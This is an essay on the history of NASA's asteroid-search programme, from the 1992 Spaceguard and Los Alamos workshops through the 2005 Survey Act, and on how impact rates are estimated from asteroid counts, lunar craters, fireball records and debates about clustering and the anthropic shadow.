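The committee designed the survey around the size of object it wanted to find. The executive summary of NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* puts the global-catastrophe threshold between one and two kilometres. Morrison (2005) recalls that the committee chose to concentrate on impacts with worldwide effects because these posed the greatest hazard. A survey therefore had to detect one-kilometre objects as far away as the inner edge of the asteroid belt, about 200 million kilometres. At that distance, a dark asteroid of this size, which reflects only 3% of sunlight, has a brightness of magnitude 22, about two and a half million times fainter than the faintest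 star visible to the naked eye. A telescope with a mirror about two metres across can still record it, and software can pick it out because it moves against the background stars.

The committee proposed six telescopes with 2.5-metre mirrors, divided between the hemispheres. Together they would cover about 6,000 square degrees each month, roughly a seventh of the sky. Construction and a coordinating centre would cost about $50 million, and operation about $10 million a year. In computer models, the network found more than 90% of the threatening asteroids over a kilometre wide within two decades. At the existing rate of discovery, the job would take more than a century. The chapter *History and Current Programs* puts the world's search effort then at fewer than a dozen full-time workers.

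The committee also claimed that the survey could reduce the risk by up to 75% within 25 years. (Chapman gives the same period for finding the 90%.) Every undiscovered asteroid contributes a little to the estimated risk. Once astronomers have calculated its orbit, they can usually rule out a collision for the next century or more, and its contribution falls almost to zero. If they find one that will hit, there should be decades to deflect it. Most of the remaining risk would come from comets on long orbits, which may appear only a year or two before they arrive.

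The committee members wrote that the threat had until then been "relatively undefined", something to discuss in terms of probabilities. A survey would check whether any particular body was going to hit the Earth in the next few centuries, so nobody would have to wait for an impact to find out. The survey also made an emergency defence largely unnecessary, since the committee thought it very unlikely that anyone would first notice a large asteroid just a few years before impact.

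### Los Alamos, January 1992

NASA held the other workshop at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in New Mexico, where scientists had built the first atomic bombs. It ran from 14 to 16 January 1992 and, according to the *Proceedings of the Near-Earth-Object Interception workshop*, covered ways to inspect, land on, irradiate, deflect or destroy an approaching object. John Rather of NASA invited many former colleagues from the weapons laboratories, added a few astronomers at the last minute, and kept the press out.

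The most prominent participant was Edward Teller, who had led the development of the hydrogen bomb and championed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars"), the American programme to shoot down nuclear missiles. Morrison (2003), drawing on notes made with Chapman, recalls that the meeting began badly. In one paper, Teller's protégé Lowell Wood and colleagues claimed that any asteroid more than four metres wide would get through the atmosphere and explode on the ground. They calculated that this happened about once a year, and that on average it killed hundreds of people and caused $60 million of damage annually.

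A stony asteroid four metres wide carries about a quarter of the energy of the Hiroshima bomb and releases nearly all of it high in the atmosphere. If such objects killed hundreds of people a year, people would have noticed the deaths. Morrison and Shoemaker explained at the first session that small asteroids do not reach the ground, and nobody challenged them. The weapons scientists then gave their prepared talks, which were mostly about how to intercept four-metre asteroids shortly before they hit. For larger asteroids, Teller suggested a bomb a million times more powerful than any yet developed.

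The astronomers wondered whether it was a coincidence that these asteroids were about the same size as a long-range missile. *Time* reported leaks from participants who thought that SDI scientists, frustrated by cuts, were using asteroids to revive their jobs. A *Wall Street Journal* headline read, "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" The suspicion was natural, since the Soviet Union had dissolved less than three weeks before the workshop. Critics also suspected some of the astronomers of wanting money for telescopes.

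In the weapons scientists' defence, Congress had asked how to destroy or divert an asteroid, and they knew more than anyone about large explosions and fast interceptors. Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos, thought the critics simply "did not want to talk about very large amounts of energy". He could point to cases where only a nuclear explosion would be strong enough, such as a large comet discovered a few months before impact. Shoemaker, who was not a weapons scientist, also suggested setting aside a few of the missiles that the United States and Russia were dismantling.

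Teller's later conduct supports both readings. He was evidently open to argument. Within months he accepted that small asteroids were harmless and that astronomers should search for large ones, and in January 1993 he seemed reconciled to doing this from the ground, which gave his laboratory little to do. But his proposals usually involved technology from the weapons programme. He had first wanted to conduct the search with satellites based on Star Wars technology, and he went on to propose probes derived from an SDI surveillance system, followed by trial deflections.

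The question of motive therefore remains open, but Wood's claim about the danger was specific enough for others to check, and it was false.

### Mellor's criticism

Mellor (2007), in *Colliding Worlds*, makes a subtler criticism, directed mainly at the astronomers, which doesn't depend on anyone having been cynical or looking for work. Felicity Mellor, who studies science communication at Imperial College London, asks why people with misgivings about weapons in space kept meeting those who wanted to put them there. She argues that they had come to understand asteroids through stories of technological salvation, in which human ingenuity defeats a threat from the sky. She calls the story's need for that ending a "narrative imperative", and argues that it drew the astronomers towards military solutions and so helped to legitimise war in space.

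A good deal of evidence fits this account. The survey took its name from a novel. In the subtitle of his commentary *The Big Wham*, the physicist and science-fiction writer Gregory Benford called for "a Strategic Defense Initiative for the Eco-System". Morrison wrote a book chapter with Teller. Governments also used asteroids in arguments about nuclear weapons. In 1996, according to a *New York Times* report that Chapman cites, Chinese officials opposed a ban on nuclear tests because the weapons might be needed against asteroids. In a 2007 report to Congress, NASA rated nuclear explosions the most effective way to deflect an asteroid, and an article in *Scientific American* presented this as an argument against abolishing nuclear weapons.

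However, her account of a story pulling the astronomers towards weapons does not easily explain why they opposed testing them when they had to choose. At a conference in Erice, Sicily, in the spring of 1993, Teller pressed for nuclear experiments on real asteroids. Morrison recounts that Shoemaker and every Spaceguard astronomer present opposed him. So did Pete Worden, the Air Force colonel who had organised the meeting. The final statement recorded that "many" participants thought building and testing could wait until there was a specific threat, and Morrison says that "many" meant nearly everyone except Teller.

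Carl Sagan was even more worried. He warned that anyone who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, and he wondered whether astronomers should look for asteroids at all. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* traces the concern about misuse to a 1964 book by Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox.

Mellor's argument is also about how scientists framed the danger, and it doesn't settle how large the danger is. Watson made his estimate in 1941, before there were nuclear weapons or rockets that could carry them. The number of asteroids that telescopes find doesn't depend on the narrative that may have motivated someone to count them.

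Mellor's argument is probably strongest on the practical connection with the military. Much of the early searching used Air Force telescopes and detectors, and in mid-1998 LINEAR, a programme in New Mexico that relied on Air Force support, made more than half of the world's discoveries. But the larger military schemes went unfunded, and the spacecraft NASA used to test deflection, fifteen years after Mellor wrote, carried no explosives.

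### NASA's reluctance and a comet

NASA did little with either workshop's report. It sent Congress shortened versions in 1993, printed few copies and issued no press release. Wesley Huntress, who ran its space science, thought the search competed with the basic research he favoured. NASA had reportedly offered $1.5 million in 1992 to improve detection, but less than $500,000 remained when it awarded the grants. Chapman blames this partly on the giggle factor and the controversy over Teller. If he is right, the weapons scientists' enthusiasm held the search back.

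Brown, by then chairman of the House science committee, tried to overcome the embarrassment by admitting it. "None of our friends, relatives, or constituents have ever been killed by an asteroid," he told a hearing in March 1993, but he argued that a search could "remove the guesswork". *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown* (Morrison 1999) reproduces his remarks. In a poll at about that time, only a quarter of Americans had heard of the hazard.

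Then Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter. Carolyn and Eugene Shoemaker and David Levy had discovered it in 1993, already in pieces. For a week in July 1994 the fragments struck the planet one after another, leaving dark spots as large as the Earth that people could see through small telescopes. Linda Billings, who later advised NASA on communication, remembers going to an open house at the Naval Observatory in Washington to watch. Officials began to pay more attention soon afterwards, according to Scientific American's *Are We Doing Enough to Protect Earth from Asteroids?*

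Astronomers learned little from the comet about how often the Earth is hit, since Jupiter is hit at least a thousand times more often. But it showed politicians that such impacts happen. Before the last fragment had struck, the House committee asked for another plan. Its amendment to the NASA authorisation bill required the agency to catalogue within ten years, "to the extent practicable", all comets and asteroids over a kilometre wide whose orbits cross the Earth's. Johnson (1995), in *Preparing for Planetary Defense*, also credits the comet with reviving the committee's interest.

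NASA asked Shoemaker to chair the group that would write the plan. He was overcommitted again, and the report was nearly a year late. The group proposed a ten-year search that would cost about $60 million in all and find two thirds of the threatening objects. When NASA forwarded the report to Congress in August 1995, it recommended against starting the search, citing its budget. Congress held no hearings. By then Republicans had taken control of the House, Dawson had left, and the public had lost interest in the comet.

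*NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, by Landis, Johnson and Fast, describes the programme as having been established in the wake of Shoemaker–Levy 9. The programme did follow the comet, but four years later, and the comet's direct effect had largely worn off after one year.

### The 1998 goal and the 2005 Act

In the late 1990s NASA's Office of Space Science adopted the goal of finding 90% of potentially hazardous asteroids over a kilometre wide within ten years. It provided little new money, apparently because some officials thought the existing searches would be enough. Other astronomers resented even the existing grants, which came from a small fund for basic research. NASA paid only a quarter of the cost of Spacewatch, and private donors covered most of the rest. The Shoemakers said they received nothing from NASA in the year they found their comet.

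In March 1998 a false alarm about the asteroid 1997 XF11 made front pages. Two months later, at a House subcommittee hearing, members of both parties criticised NASA for neglecting the hazard. Carl Pilcher, who ran NASA's solar system programme, promised to pursue the Shoemaker group's goals. In July NASA announced an office for near-Earth objects at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. The resulting "Spaceguard goal" was to find 90% of near-Earth objects over a kilometre wide by 2008, according to the House Committee on Science's *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2003), the record of a later hearing.

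This goal was a promise NASA made under political pressure, but Congress later wrote a more demanding one into law. In 2003 a team working for NASA recommended extending the search to objects 140 metres wide, to remove most of the risk that the first survey would leave. Congress adopted that size in the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005. It required NASA to find, track and characterise 90% of all near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by the end of 2020.

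The new law came with too little money. The figures below come from Chapman, the House Committee on Science and The Space Review, and do not all cover the same activities.

| Year | NASA spending | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| About 1998 | $1.4–1.8 million | Searches |
| 2001 and 2002 | $3.5 million a year | Survey work |
| 2009 | Under $4 million | Searches |
| 2014 | $40 million | Near-Earth object programme |
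| 2022 | About $150 million | All planetary defence, including a deflection test |

In 2009, four years after the Act, NASA was still spending less than half of the $10 million a year that Morrison's committee had wanted for operations alone. Spending then rose tenfold. According to The Space Review, this was because the Obama administration had cancelled a plan to return astronauts to the Moon and wanted to send them to a near-Earth asteroid instead, so it needed to know more about such asteroids. A new appreciation of the danger had little to do with the increase. The astronauts never went, but the search kept its larger budget.

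An asteroid exploded over the city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013 and injured well over a thousand people, but this did not produce immediate urgency. A month later, a House committee asked Charles Bolden, the head of NASA, about the danger of a catastrophic impact, and he replied, "This is not an issue that we should worry about in the near term." Marks (2015) quotes him in *Heaven Can't Wait*, a critique of the policy. Bolden's answer was reasonable as a statement of probability, but it is an odd argument against a search whose benefit depends on starting decades early. In 2016 NASA formally took on planetary defence, the work of finding dangerous objects and preparing to deflect them. *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, 2022) connects this change with Chelyabinsk.

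NASA missed the 2020 deadline, having found well under half of the estimated population. Its best hope of reaching 90% is NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that detects asteroids by their heat, including dark ones that reflect little sunlight. In its budget proposal for 2023, NASA cut the telescope's funding and postponed the launch, then planned for 2026, by at least two years.

### Why a percentage helped

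In 1990 the House committee asked for a "substantially" higher detection rate, a goal too vague for anyone to tell when NASA had met it. Its 1994 amendment set a definite goal, a catalogue of all the large objects, but astronomers could never certify that the catalogue was complete because they cannot list the asteroids they have missed.

A target of 90% avoids both difficulties. Astronomers estimate the whole population from the part they have sampled, then publish the estimated fraction they have found, which they call completeness. They also don't have to find the last few objects, which would take a disproportionate share of the effort because their orbits may keep them far away or hidden in the Sun's glare for decades.

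Early in 1993, Time reported that astronomers had found about 100 Earth-crossing asteroids over a kilometre wide and thought that 2,000 more remained undiscovered. By that estimate, the catalogue was about 5% complete. If there were only 1,000 such asteroids altogether, the same catalogue would have been 10% complete. The completeness target became a reliable measure only because astronomers could also check the population estimate and correct it as the survey went on.

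The percentage also let people measure the search's progress without agreeing on the least testable part of the warning, the size at which an asteroid would cause a global catastrophe. Morrison's committee used that threshold to choose a minimum size for the search. A congressman who doubted that a one-kilometre asteroid would end civilisation could still compare the number NASA had found with the goal. The same is true of the 140-metre target, which is why people can state how far short of it NASA fell in 2020.

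However, a survey could reach 90% completeness and leave the danger from long-period comets almost unchanged. One of the undiscovered asteroids could also be on course to hit Earth.

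## How often do impacts of each size happen, and how is that known?

The second auxiliary claim is about how often asteroids hit the Earth. Astronomers calculate this from the same population estimate that is behind these percentages. When NASA adopted its 90% goal in 1998, the usual estimate for objects over a kilometre wide was about 2,000, and it has since fallen by more than half.

Researchers can calculate the rate in two ways. They can count the craters on a part of the Moon whose age they know and divide by that age, which gives an average over billions of years. Or they can count the asteroids now near the Earth and multiply by the chance that each will hit it in a given year, which gives the present rate. The two methods rest on mostly different assumptions, so agreement between them would be evidence that both are about right.

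### Craters on the Moon

The Moon's dark plains, the maria, are lava that mostly solidified more than three billion years ago, and little except impacts has disturbed them since. Laboratories dated Apollo rocks from several of these plains by the decay of their radioactive elements. Dividing the number of craters per square kilometre on a plain by its age gives the average rate at which craters have formed there.

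To convert this to an impact rate for the Earth, researchers need the size of the asteroid that made each crater. In *NEOMOD 3*, Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024) use a formula in which an asteroid a kilometre wide makes a lunar crater about 20 kilometres wide, and one 40 metres wide makes a crater about a kilometre wide. They also assume that 20 asteroids hit the Earth for every one that hits the Moon, because the Earth has 13 times the area and its stronger gravity pulls in more asteroids.

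Large craters are scarce, which limits the method. By a recent estimate, a kilometre-wide asteroid hits the Earth every 640,000 years on average. If that is right, one hits the Moon every 13 million years, and about 230 craters of 20 kilometres or more should form there in three billion years. The maria cover about a sixth of the Moon, so they should have about 40 of these craters, and chance alone could easily shift that count by 15%. Researchers can add craters from the older highlands, but the impact rate was different when those formed. *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth* (Chapman, 2004) puts the rate four billion years ago at thousands of times today's. Small craters are plentiful but less reliable, because debris from large impacts also makes craters.

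In *The Impact Hazard* (1993), Morrison, Chapman and Slovic still considered impact rates estimated from the asteroid population less certain than those estimated from craters on the lunar maria. By the end of 1992, astronomers had catalogued only 163 asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit, and had found fewer than 10% of the kilometre-wide ones. Morrison and colleagues therefore used a curve for impact rates that Eugene Shoemaker had published in 1983, which fitted the lunar craters. The Spaceguard committee had used the same curve.

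### From a point of light to a diameter

An asteroid appears as a point of light in most telescopes. Once astronomers know its orbit, they can work out its distance and calculate how bright it would look if it were fully lit and one Earth–Sun distance from both the Sun and the observer. This standardised brightness is called its absolute magnitude, H. A smaller H means a brighter object, and a difference of five units corresponds to a factor of a hundred in brightness.

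A small pale asteroid can be as bright as a large dark one, so the diameter also depends on the albedo, *p*, the share of sunlight that the surface reflects:

*D* = (1329 km / √*p*) × 10^(−H/5)

For an asteroid with H = 17.75 and a typical albedo of 0.14, the square root of the albedo is 0.374, and 1329 divided by 0.374 is about 3,552. Multiplying by 10^(−3.55), or 0.000282, gives a width of 1.00 kilometre. Astronomers therefore often count objects brighter than H = 17.75 to estimate the number over a kilometre wide. Similarly, H = 22 corresponds to 140 metres. But the width depends heavily on albedo. At H = 17.75, an asteroid is 2.2 kilometres wide if it reflects 3% of sunlight, but only 590 metres wide if it reflects 40%.

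Astronomers also cannot find the typical albedo from the asteroids that ordinary surveys detect, because these surveys favour pale ones. Nesvorný and colleagues work through a case in which a quarter of all asteroids are dark, but only 2.5% of those brighter than a given H are dark.

NEOWISE, the asteroid search that used NASA's WISE satellite, avoided most of this problem by detecting heat. Dark asteroids absorb more sunlight and are slightly easier to see in the infrared. But the satellite detected 428 near-Earth objects in 2010 before its coolant ran out, whereas the Catalina Sky Survey, in Arizona, detected more than 15,000 between 2013 and 2022. Nesvorný and colleagues therefore took the number of objects at each H from Catalina and the albedos from NEOWISE.

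### Counting what nobody has seen

The share of a survey's detected asteroids that are already in the catalogue indicates how complete the catalogue is. Suppose a survey detects 100 asteroids of a certain brightness and 80 of them are already known. The catalogue then contains about 80% of the population, so if it lists 400 such asteroids, there are about 500 altogether. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and seeing what share of the next catch is marked.

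Known asteroids tend to be easier to detect than unknown ones, which is partly why they are known, but the calculation assumes they are no easier. Suppose 500 of 1,000 asteroids are easy to detect because their orbits often bring them into view, and the other 500 are hard to detect. The catalogue lists 450 of the easy ones and 150 of the hard ones, so it is 60% complete. A new survey detects 400 easy ones, of which 360 are known, and 100 hard ones, of which 30 are known. In total, 390 of the 500 detected asteroids, or 78%, are already in the catalogue. An astronomer who took 78% to be the catalogue's completeness would estimate a population of 769, which is nearly a quarter too low.

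Harris and Chodas corrected for this by running simulated surveys on a model population (*The population of near-earth asteroids revisited and updated*, 2021). They analysed four real surveys separately and found no significant differences between them. Replacing the model's orbits with newer ones hardly changed the estimate. However, the method needs many repeat detections, and there are too few of these for asteroids smaller than about 55 metres (H = 24).

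Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2023), in *NEOMOD 2*, instead measured what Catalina's telescope misses. For each set of images, they compared a list of every known asteroid that should have been in view with a record of those the software had detected. This gave them the chance of detection at each brightness on each night. They then simulated asteroids on every kind of orbit and calculated what fraction the telescope would have detected. If it would have detected a quarter of the asteroids on a certain kind of orbit, and it did detect 50, there are about 200.

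They also needed to know which orbits are common. They simulated asteroids escaping from eleven regions of the asteroid belt, added comets as a twelfth source, and looked for the mix of these sources that best matched Catalina's detections.

An earlier version of this model led to a new prediction about how asteroids spin. Many near-Earth asteroids escape from a zone in which an asteroid goes round the Sun three times while Jupiter goes round once, so Jupiter keeps pulling on it in the same way. Belt asteroids drift into the zone because they absorb sunlight and recoil slightly as they give off the heat, and their spin determines which way they drift. The zone could supply enough large near-Earth asteroids only if those beside it were drifting at almost the maximum speed. Nesvorný and colleagues therefore suggested that asteroids just beside the zone on the side nearer the Sun spin upright,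 in the direction of their orbit, and that those just beyond it spin the opposite way. Josef Ďurech and Josef Hanuš confirmed this in 2023 from how the asteroids' brightness varies as they turn. The prediction was about the supply of asteroids, not the danger from them, but it could have failed, and the impact rate depends on the same model.

### How the estimate fell

In 1992, the Spaceguard committee used an estimate of about 2,000 objects over a kilometre wide. *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, Chapman's 1998 testimony to Congress, still gave "at least 2,000", of which astronomers had found about 245. *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids* (Morrison, 2005) gave an estimate of 1,100. In 2011, Amy Mainzer and colleagues published the first NEOWISE estimate. In 2018, Mikael Granvik and colleagues published the model of orbits that later studies built on.

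| Source | Estimated number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Chapman, 1998 | At least 2,000 | H below 18 |
| Morrison, 2005 | 1,100 ± 100 | Over 1 km |
| Mainzer and colleagues, 2011 | 981 ± 19 | Over 1 km |
| Granvik and colleagues, 2018 | About 960 | H below 17.75 |
| Harris and Chodas, 2021 | 940 ± 10 | H below 17.75 |
| Nesvorný and colleagues, 2023 | 936 ± 29 | H below 17.75 |
| Nesvorný and colleagues, 2024 | 830 ± 60 | Over 1 km |

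Part of the early fall in the estimates comes from a change of definition. An object of H = 18 with the usual albedo is only 890 metres wide, and moving the limit to H = 17.75 would cut a count of 2,000 to about 1,600. But Chapman counted only asteroids that could strike the Earth, while the later figures also include near-Earth objects that stay clear of it, which raises them. So most of the fall comes from correcting an earlier overestimate of how many large asteroids there were.

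The last few rows agree closely, but the margins of error are narrower than they should be. Harris and Chodas found that their own earlier estimates were affected by a rounding error. The Minor Planet Center, which keeps the world's catalogue, had rounded H to one decimal place, which shifted the boundaries of their brightness classes by 0.05. Because fainter objects are much more numerous, this shift changes the count by about 5%.

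The brightness values in the catalogue have also changed. It listed 898 objects brighter than H = 17.75 in August 2020, 854 in October 2022 and 805 in March 2023. The count fell because better measurements showed that many asteroids were slightly fainter than previously listed, and nearly a hundred no longer met the cutoff. Nesvorný and colleagues calculate that the last of these revisions would lower their estimate from 936 to 882. The "± 10" of Harris and Chodas is a fair measure of the counting uncertainty with the catalogue they had, but it doesn't allow for errors in the catalogue.

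The figure of 830 is lower still because it is based on diameter, calculated with a range of albedos rather than a single typical one. Harris and Chodas warned that small uncertainties in the albedos make any count by diameter much less certain than a count by H.

Estimates of the number of smaller objects rose. Mainzer and colleagues estimated that there were 20,500 over 100 metres. In 2024 Nesvorný and colleagues put the number at 30,000, including 20,000 over 140 metres, the size specified in the 2005 Act. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) gives 22,800 over 140 metres. Estimates of the share already found therefore differ too, from 38% in Grav (2023) to just under half in *NEOMOD 2*. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) gives about 40% for objects between 140 metres and a kilometre.

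The size-frequency distribution is roughly a power law, in which the number of objects wider than *D* is proportional to *D*^(−*s*). The exponent *s* varies with size. *The depletion of the asteroid belt and the impact history* (2025) uses values of *s* from the model by Granvik and colleagues. Around a kilometre, *s* is 2.1, so halving the diameter multiplies the number of objects by 4.3. Between 90 and 560 metres, *s* is 1.61 and the factor is only 3. Below 90 metres, *s* is 2.79 and the factor is almost 7. Applying the kilometre-scale exponent to smaller sizes would therefore overestimate the number of 140-metre asteroids.

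### From a count to a rate

An asteroid stays in near-Earth space for an average of 6.3 million years before it falls into the Sun, hits a planet or leaves the region, according to *The depletion of the asteroid belt and the impact history*. To find the chance that it hits the Earth in that time, Nesvorný and colleagues followed 100,000 simulated asteroids from each source and recorded every collision.

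The chance of impact per million years is 0.00153 for an object of H = 15 and 0.0021 for one of H = 20. Interpolating gives about 0.00184 at H = 17.75. Multiplying this by 830 objects gives 1.53 impacts per million years, or one every 650,000 years. A more careful calculation by Nesvorný and colleagues, which allows for the spread of albedos, gives a range of 570,000 to 660,000 years, with 640,000 as their preferred figure. In 2020, Alessandro Morbidelli and colleagues had estimated 750,000 years, using a different population and impact probability.

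The table gives the corresponding results for other sizes. All are from the 2024 paper except the number of objects over 5 kilometres, which is calculated from their impact rate.

| Wider than | Estimated number | Average time between impacts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 6.5 million | About 40 years |
| 140 m | 20,000 | About 20,000 years |
| 1 km | 830 | About 640,000 years |
| 5 km | About 20 | About 33 million years |

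If the power law extends to slightly larger objects, a 10-kilometre object hits Earth about once every 170 million years. Counting asteroids therefore gives a far narrower range for the rate of such impacts than the single impact at the end of the Cretaceous could.

The interval for a kilometre-wide object is more than six times the 100,000 years Chapman gave in 1998, so the estimated chance of such an impact in a given century has fallen from one in a thousand to about one in 6,400. The lower count explains a good part of this, because 2,000 objects, each with today's estimated impact probability, would give an interval of 270,000 years. Chapman also gave the energy of a kilometre-wide object as 30,000 megatons, less than half the 65,000 calculated earlier for a stony asteroid. If he read the interval off a curve plotted by energy, as Shoemaker's was, it applied to an asteroid about 770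 metres wide, and asteroids of that size hit 1.7 times as often as kilometre-wide ones. Comets, which he included, and some rounding could account for the rest.

The revision also lowers the estimated rate of impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe. In 1993 Morrison and colleagues set their nominal threshold for such a catastrophe at 500,000 megatons, which they converted to an object about 1.6 kilometres wide, and expected one impact of that size every 500,000 years. Extrapolating today's rate for one-kilometre objects to that size, using a power law with an exponent of 2.1, gives one about every 1.7 million years. The programme's own measurements therefore imply a rate less than a third of what its founders had told Congress.

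Estimates agree less for 140-metre objects. Harris and Chodas give an average of 37,000 years between impacts. *NEOMOD 2*, by Nesvorný and colleagues, gives 21,400 years, or a 4.5% chance of an impact in the next thousand years. Harris and Chodas used the same impact probability for asteroids of every size, whereas in the simulations by Nesvorný and colleagues, small asteroids tend to come from a part of the belt that sends more of them towards the Earth. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* gives about 11,000 years, but describes its method as limited by small-number statistics. It also lists estimates made since 1993, which range from 2,000 to 100,000 years.

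*Apophis source population and Earth encounter frequency of Apophis-like bodies* (2026) applies similar reasoning to near misses. The asteroid Apophis, a few hundred metres wide, will pass about 38,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre in April 2029. The paper estimates that an object over 420 metres wide comes this close once every 4,620 years on average, give or take 720. In 2021, Davide Farnocchia and Paul Chodas calculated an average interval of 7,500 years. They used a 10% smaller population and a slightly lower impact probability, and treated the Earth's gravity in less detail.

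### Do the two methods agree?

Nesvorný and colleagues used their asteroid count to predict how many craters of each size should form on the Moon, and compared the prediction with two standard crater counts, by William Hartmann (1995) and by Gerhard Neukum and colleagues (2001). The predicted curve lies roughly between the two. It bends where Hartmann's does, at a crater diameter of about 1.5 kilometres, but is lower than his overall.

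A census of asteroids taken over a decade roughly agrees with craters accumulated over billions of years, though the crater counts themselves differ from one another. The present impact rate therefore can't be very far from the long-term average, but it may be somewhat higher. In 2019 Sara Mazrouei and colleagues dated large young craters on the Moon and concluded that the rate had risen by a factor of 2.6 about 290 million years ago, though others have disputed their statistics.

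### Fireballs

Small asteroids hit Earth often enough for people to count them. Since the 1990s, sensors on American government satellites have recorded the flashes of asteroids exploding in the atmosphere. *Predictions of Imminent Earth Impactors Discovered by LSST* (2026) uses a list of 343 impactors, most of them around a metre wide, that hit between the start of 1994 and the start of 2026, or about 11 a year.

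The sensors measure energy, which researchers convert into size by assuming a density. Astronomers saw a few of these objects in space before they hit, which lets researchers check the conversion. For 2018 LA, telescopes measured an absolute magnitude (H) of 30.55. This falls between the values implied by the energy of its fireball, which were 29.57 if the object was pale and 31.05 if it was dark. For 2022 EB5, the measured H was fainter than both calculated values.

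Objects over 10 metres wide appear to hit more often in the fireball record than in estimates based on telescope surveys. In 2002 Peter Brown and colleagues calculated from satellite data that one arrives about every 10 years, with an uncertainty of a factor of two. At least three have arrived in about 20 years, including the one over Chelyabinsk. *NEOMOD 3* estimates one every 40 years and calls the discrepancy "a problem". Harris and Chodas come closer, with one every 19 years, but they had steepened their curve for the smallest asteroids partly to fit the fireball data, so their result is not an independent check.

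Researchers have suggested several sources for the missing impactors. One is the break-up of loosely bound asteroids, which the Earth's gravity could pull apart when they pass very close. The fragments would stay on orbits that lead back to the Earth. Catalina did detect more small asteroids on such orbits than the model predicted. When Nesvorný and colleagues added these break-ups to the model in 2023, the interval between 10-metre impacts dropped from 29 years to 17.

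Later evidence has not favoured this explanation. Chow and Brown (2025), in *Decameter-sized Earth impactors*, studied the orbits of fourteen large fireballs and found no strong sign that recent break-ups had produced the excess. *NEO Colors from The Mission Accessible Near-Earth Object Survey (MANOS)* (2026) tests the explanation using asteroids' colours. If break-ups had produced the excess, dark, carbon-rich asteroids should be more common among the small objects, because they should break up more readily than stony ones, but the survey found no such increase.

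Comets may also explain part of the gap. According to *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (2026), adding the short-period comets whose orbits Jupiter controls would raise the modelled rate by 50% and close half the gap. Six of the fourteen fireballs had orbits intermediate between those of comets and asteroids, but nobody has directly confirmed that comets contribute. Small asteroids may also be darker than the model assumes. Each would then be larger than the model estimates from its brightness, so more of them would exceed 10 metres.

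The dispute barely affects estimates of the threat to civilisation, because 10-metre objects are harmless to almost everyone and astronomers count kilometre-wide ones separately. But it shows that telescopic estimates can be wrong by a factor of four at a size where someone can check them.

### Do impacts come in clusters?

An average interval is a good guide to the next century only if impacts are scattered randomly in time. The British astronomers Victor Clube and Bill Napier argued from the late 1970s onwards that impacts come in clusters. In their view, a giant comet, perhaps 100 kilometres wide, entered the inner solar system tens of thousands of years ago and has been breaking up ever since. They identified its remains as the Taurid complex, which includes Comet Encke, several asteroids and the streams of dust that cause the Taurid meteor showers. They argued that every few thousand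 years the Earth passes through the densest part of this debris and is bombarded for a century or more. They suspected that the Tunguska object came from the complex, because it arrived on 30 June, when one of the Taurid showers is near its peak.

If they were right, the average would be misleading. If 90% of impacts of some size happened during a tenth of the time, the rate would be nine times the average during a bombardment and a ninth of the average at other times. The lunar crater count would be the same either way, because it includes every impact since the lava set.

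Morrison and colleagues mentioned the idea of clustering in 1993 but treated impacts as random in their calculation. The assumption was convenient, and they offered no evidence against clustering.

One prediction of the idea has been confirmed. In the 1990s David Asher and others calculated that Jupiter's gravity should hold some of the Taurid debris together in a swarm, and worked out the years in which the Earth would pass near it. Observers recorded unusually many bright Taurid fireballs in 2005 and 2015, as forecast. So the swarm exists, and the rate at which small debris hits the Earth varies over time.

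The larger claim, that the swarm could threaten civilisation, has less support. The swarm would have to contain many objects hundreds of metres wide or more, which telescopes can look for. Quanzhi Ye and colleagues searched for them with a wide-field camera in California when the swarm came close in 2022, and concluded that it could contain no more than a dozen or so objects over 100 metres. They inferred a parent comet about 10 kilometres wide, with a thousandth of the volume of the one Clube and Napier proposed. Some impacts by 10-metre objects remain unexplained, but *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* concludes that nobody has shown there are enough Taurids of that size to account for them.

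Napier also linked the comet to an abrupt cooling about 12,900 years ago, at the start of the Younger Dryas period. Other researchers have disputed most of the physical evidence for an impact then.

A swarm might also escape notice if it followed orbits that surveys rarely cover. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* finds that the asteroids seen approaching the Earth have orbits much like those of the known population. It concludes that the undiscovered ones probably do too, unless asteroid discovery has always had some unnoticed bias. Long-period comets are an exception, because a burst of them could arrive from the outer solar system with little warning. Morrison and colleagues put the comets' contribution at less than a quarter of the asteroid rate.

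### Could the Earth's own past mislead us?

In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom raised a different objection to estimating rates from the past. If an impact had sterilised the Earth a million years ago, nobody would be here to find the crater. However common such disasters are, observers will always find that their planet has recently escaped them, so their absence from the Earth's recent record seems to be poor evidence that they are rare.

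Let *P* be the probability that a catastrophe happens in some past period, and *Q* the probability that observers exist afterwards if it does. For simplicity, assume that observers are certain to exist if it doesn't. The probability that observers find a catastrophe in their past is then

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

With *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1, this is 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%. Among many planets like this one, half would suffer the catastrophe, but only one in eleven of those with observers would have it in its past. If *Q* is zero, no observers would find such a catastrophe in their planet's past. The effect is strongest for the worst disasters.

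Not everyone accepts that this calls for a correction. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record is not biased in the way survivors' records usually are. One reason for doubt is that if sterilising impacts were common, there would probably be no observers here, so our existence is some evidence that they are rare. The strength of this evidence depends on disputed questions about how to reason from one's own existence.

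For impacts, researchers can largely avoid the dispute by looking at the Moon. The same population of asteroids strikes the Earth and the Moon, and no one's existence depends on whether a crater formed in the lunar maria. If kilometre-wide asteroids had been hitting the Earth ten times as often as telescope observations imply, the maria should have some 400 large craters rather than 40.

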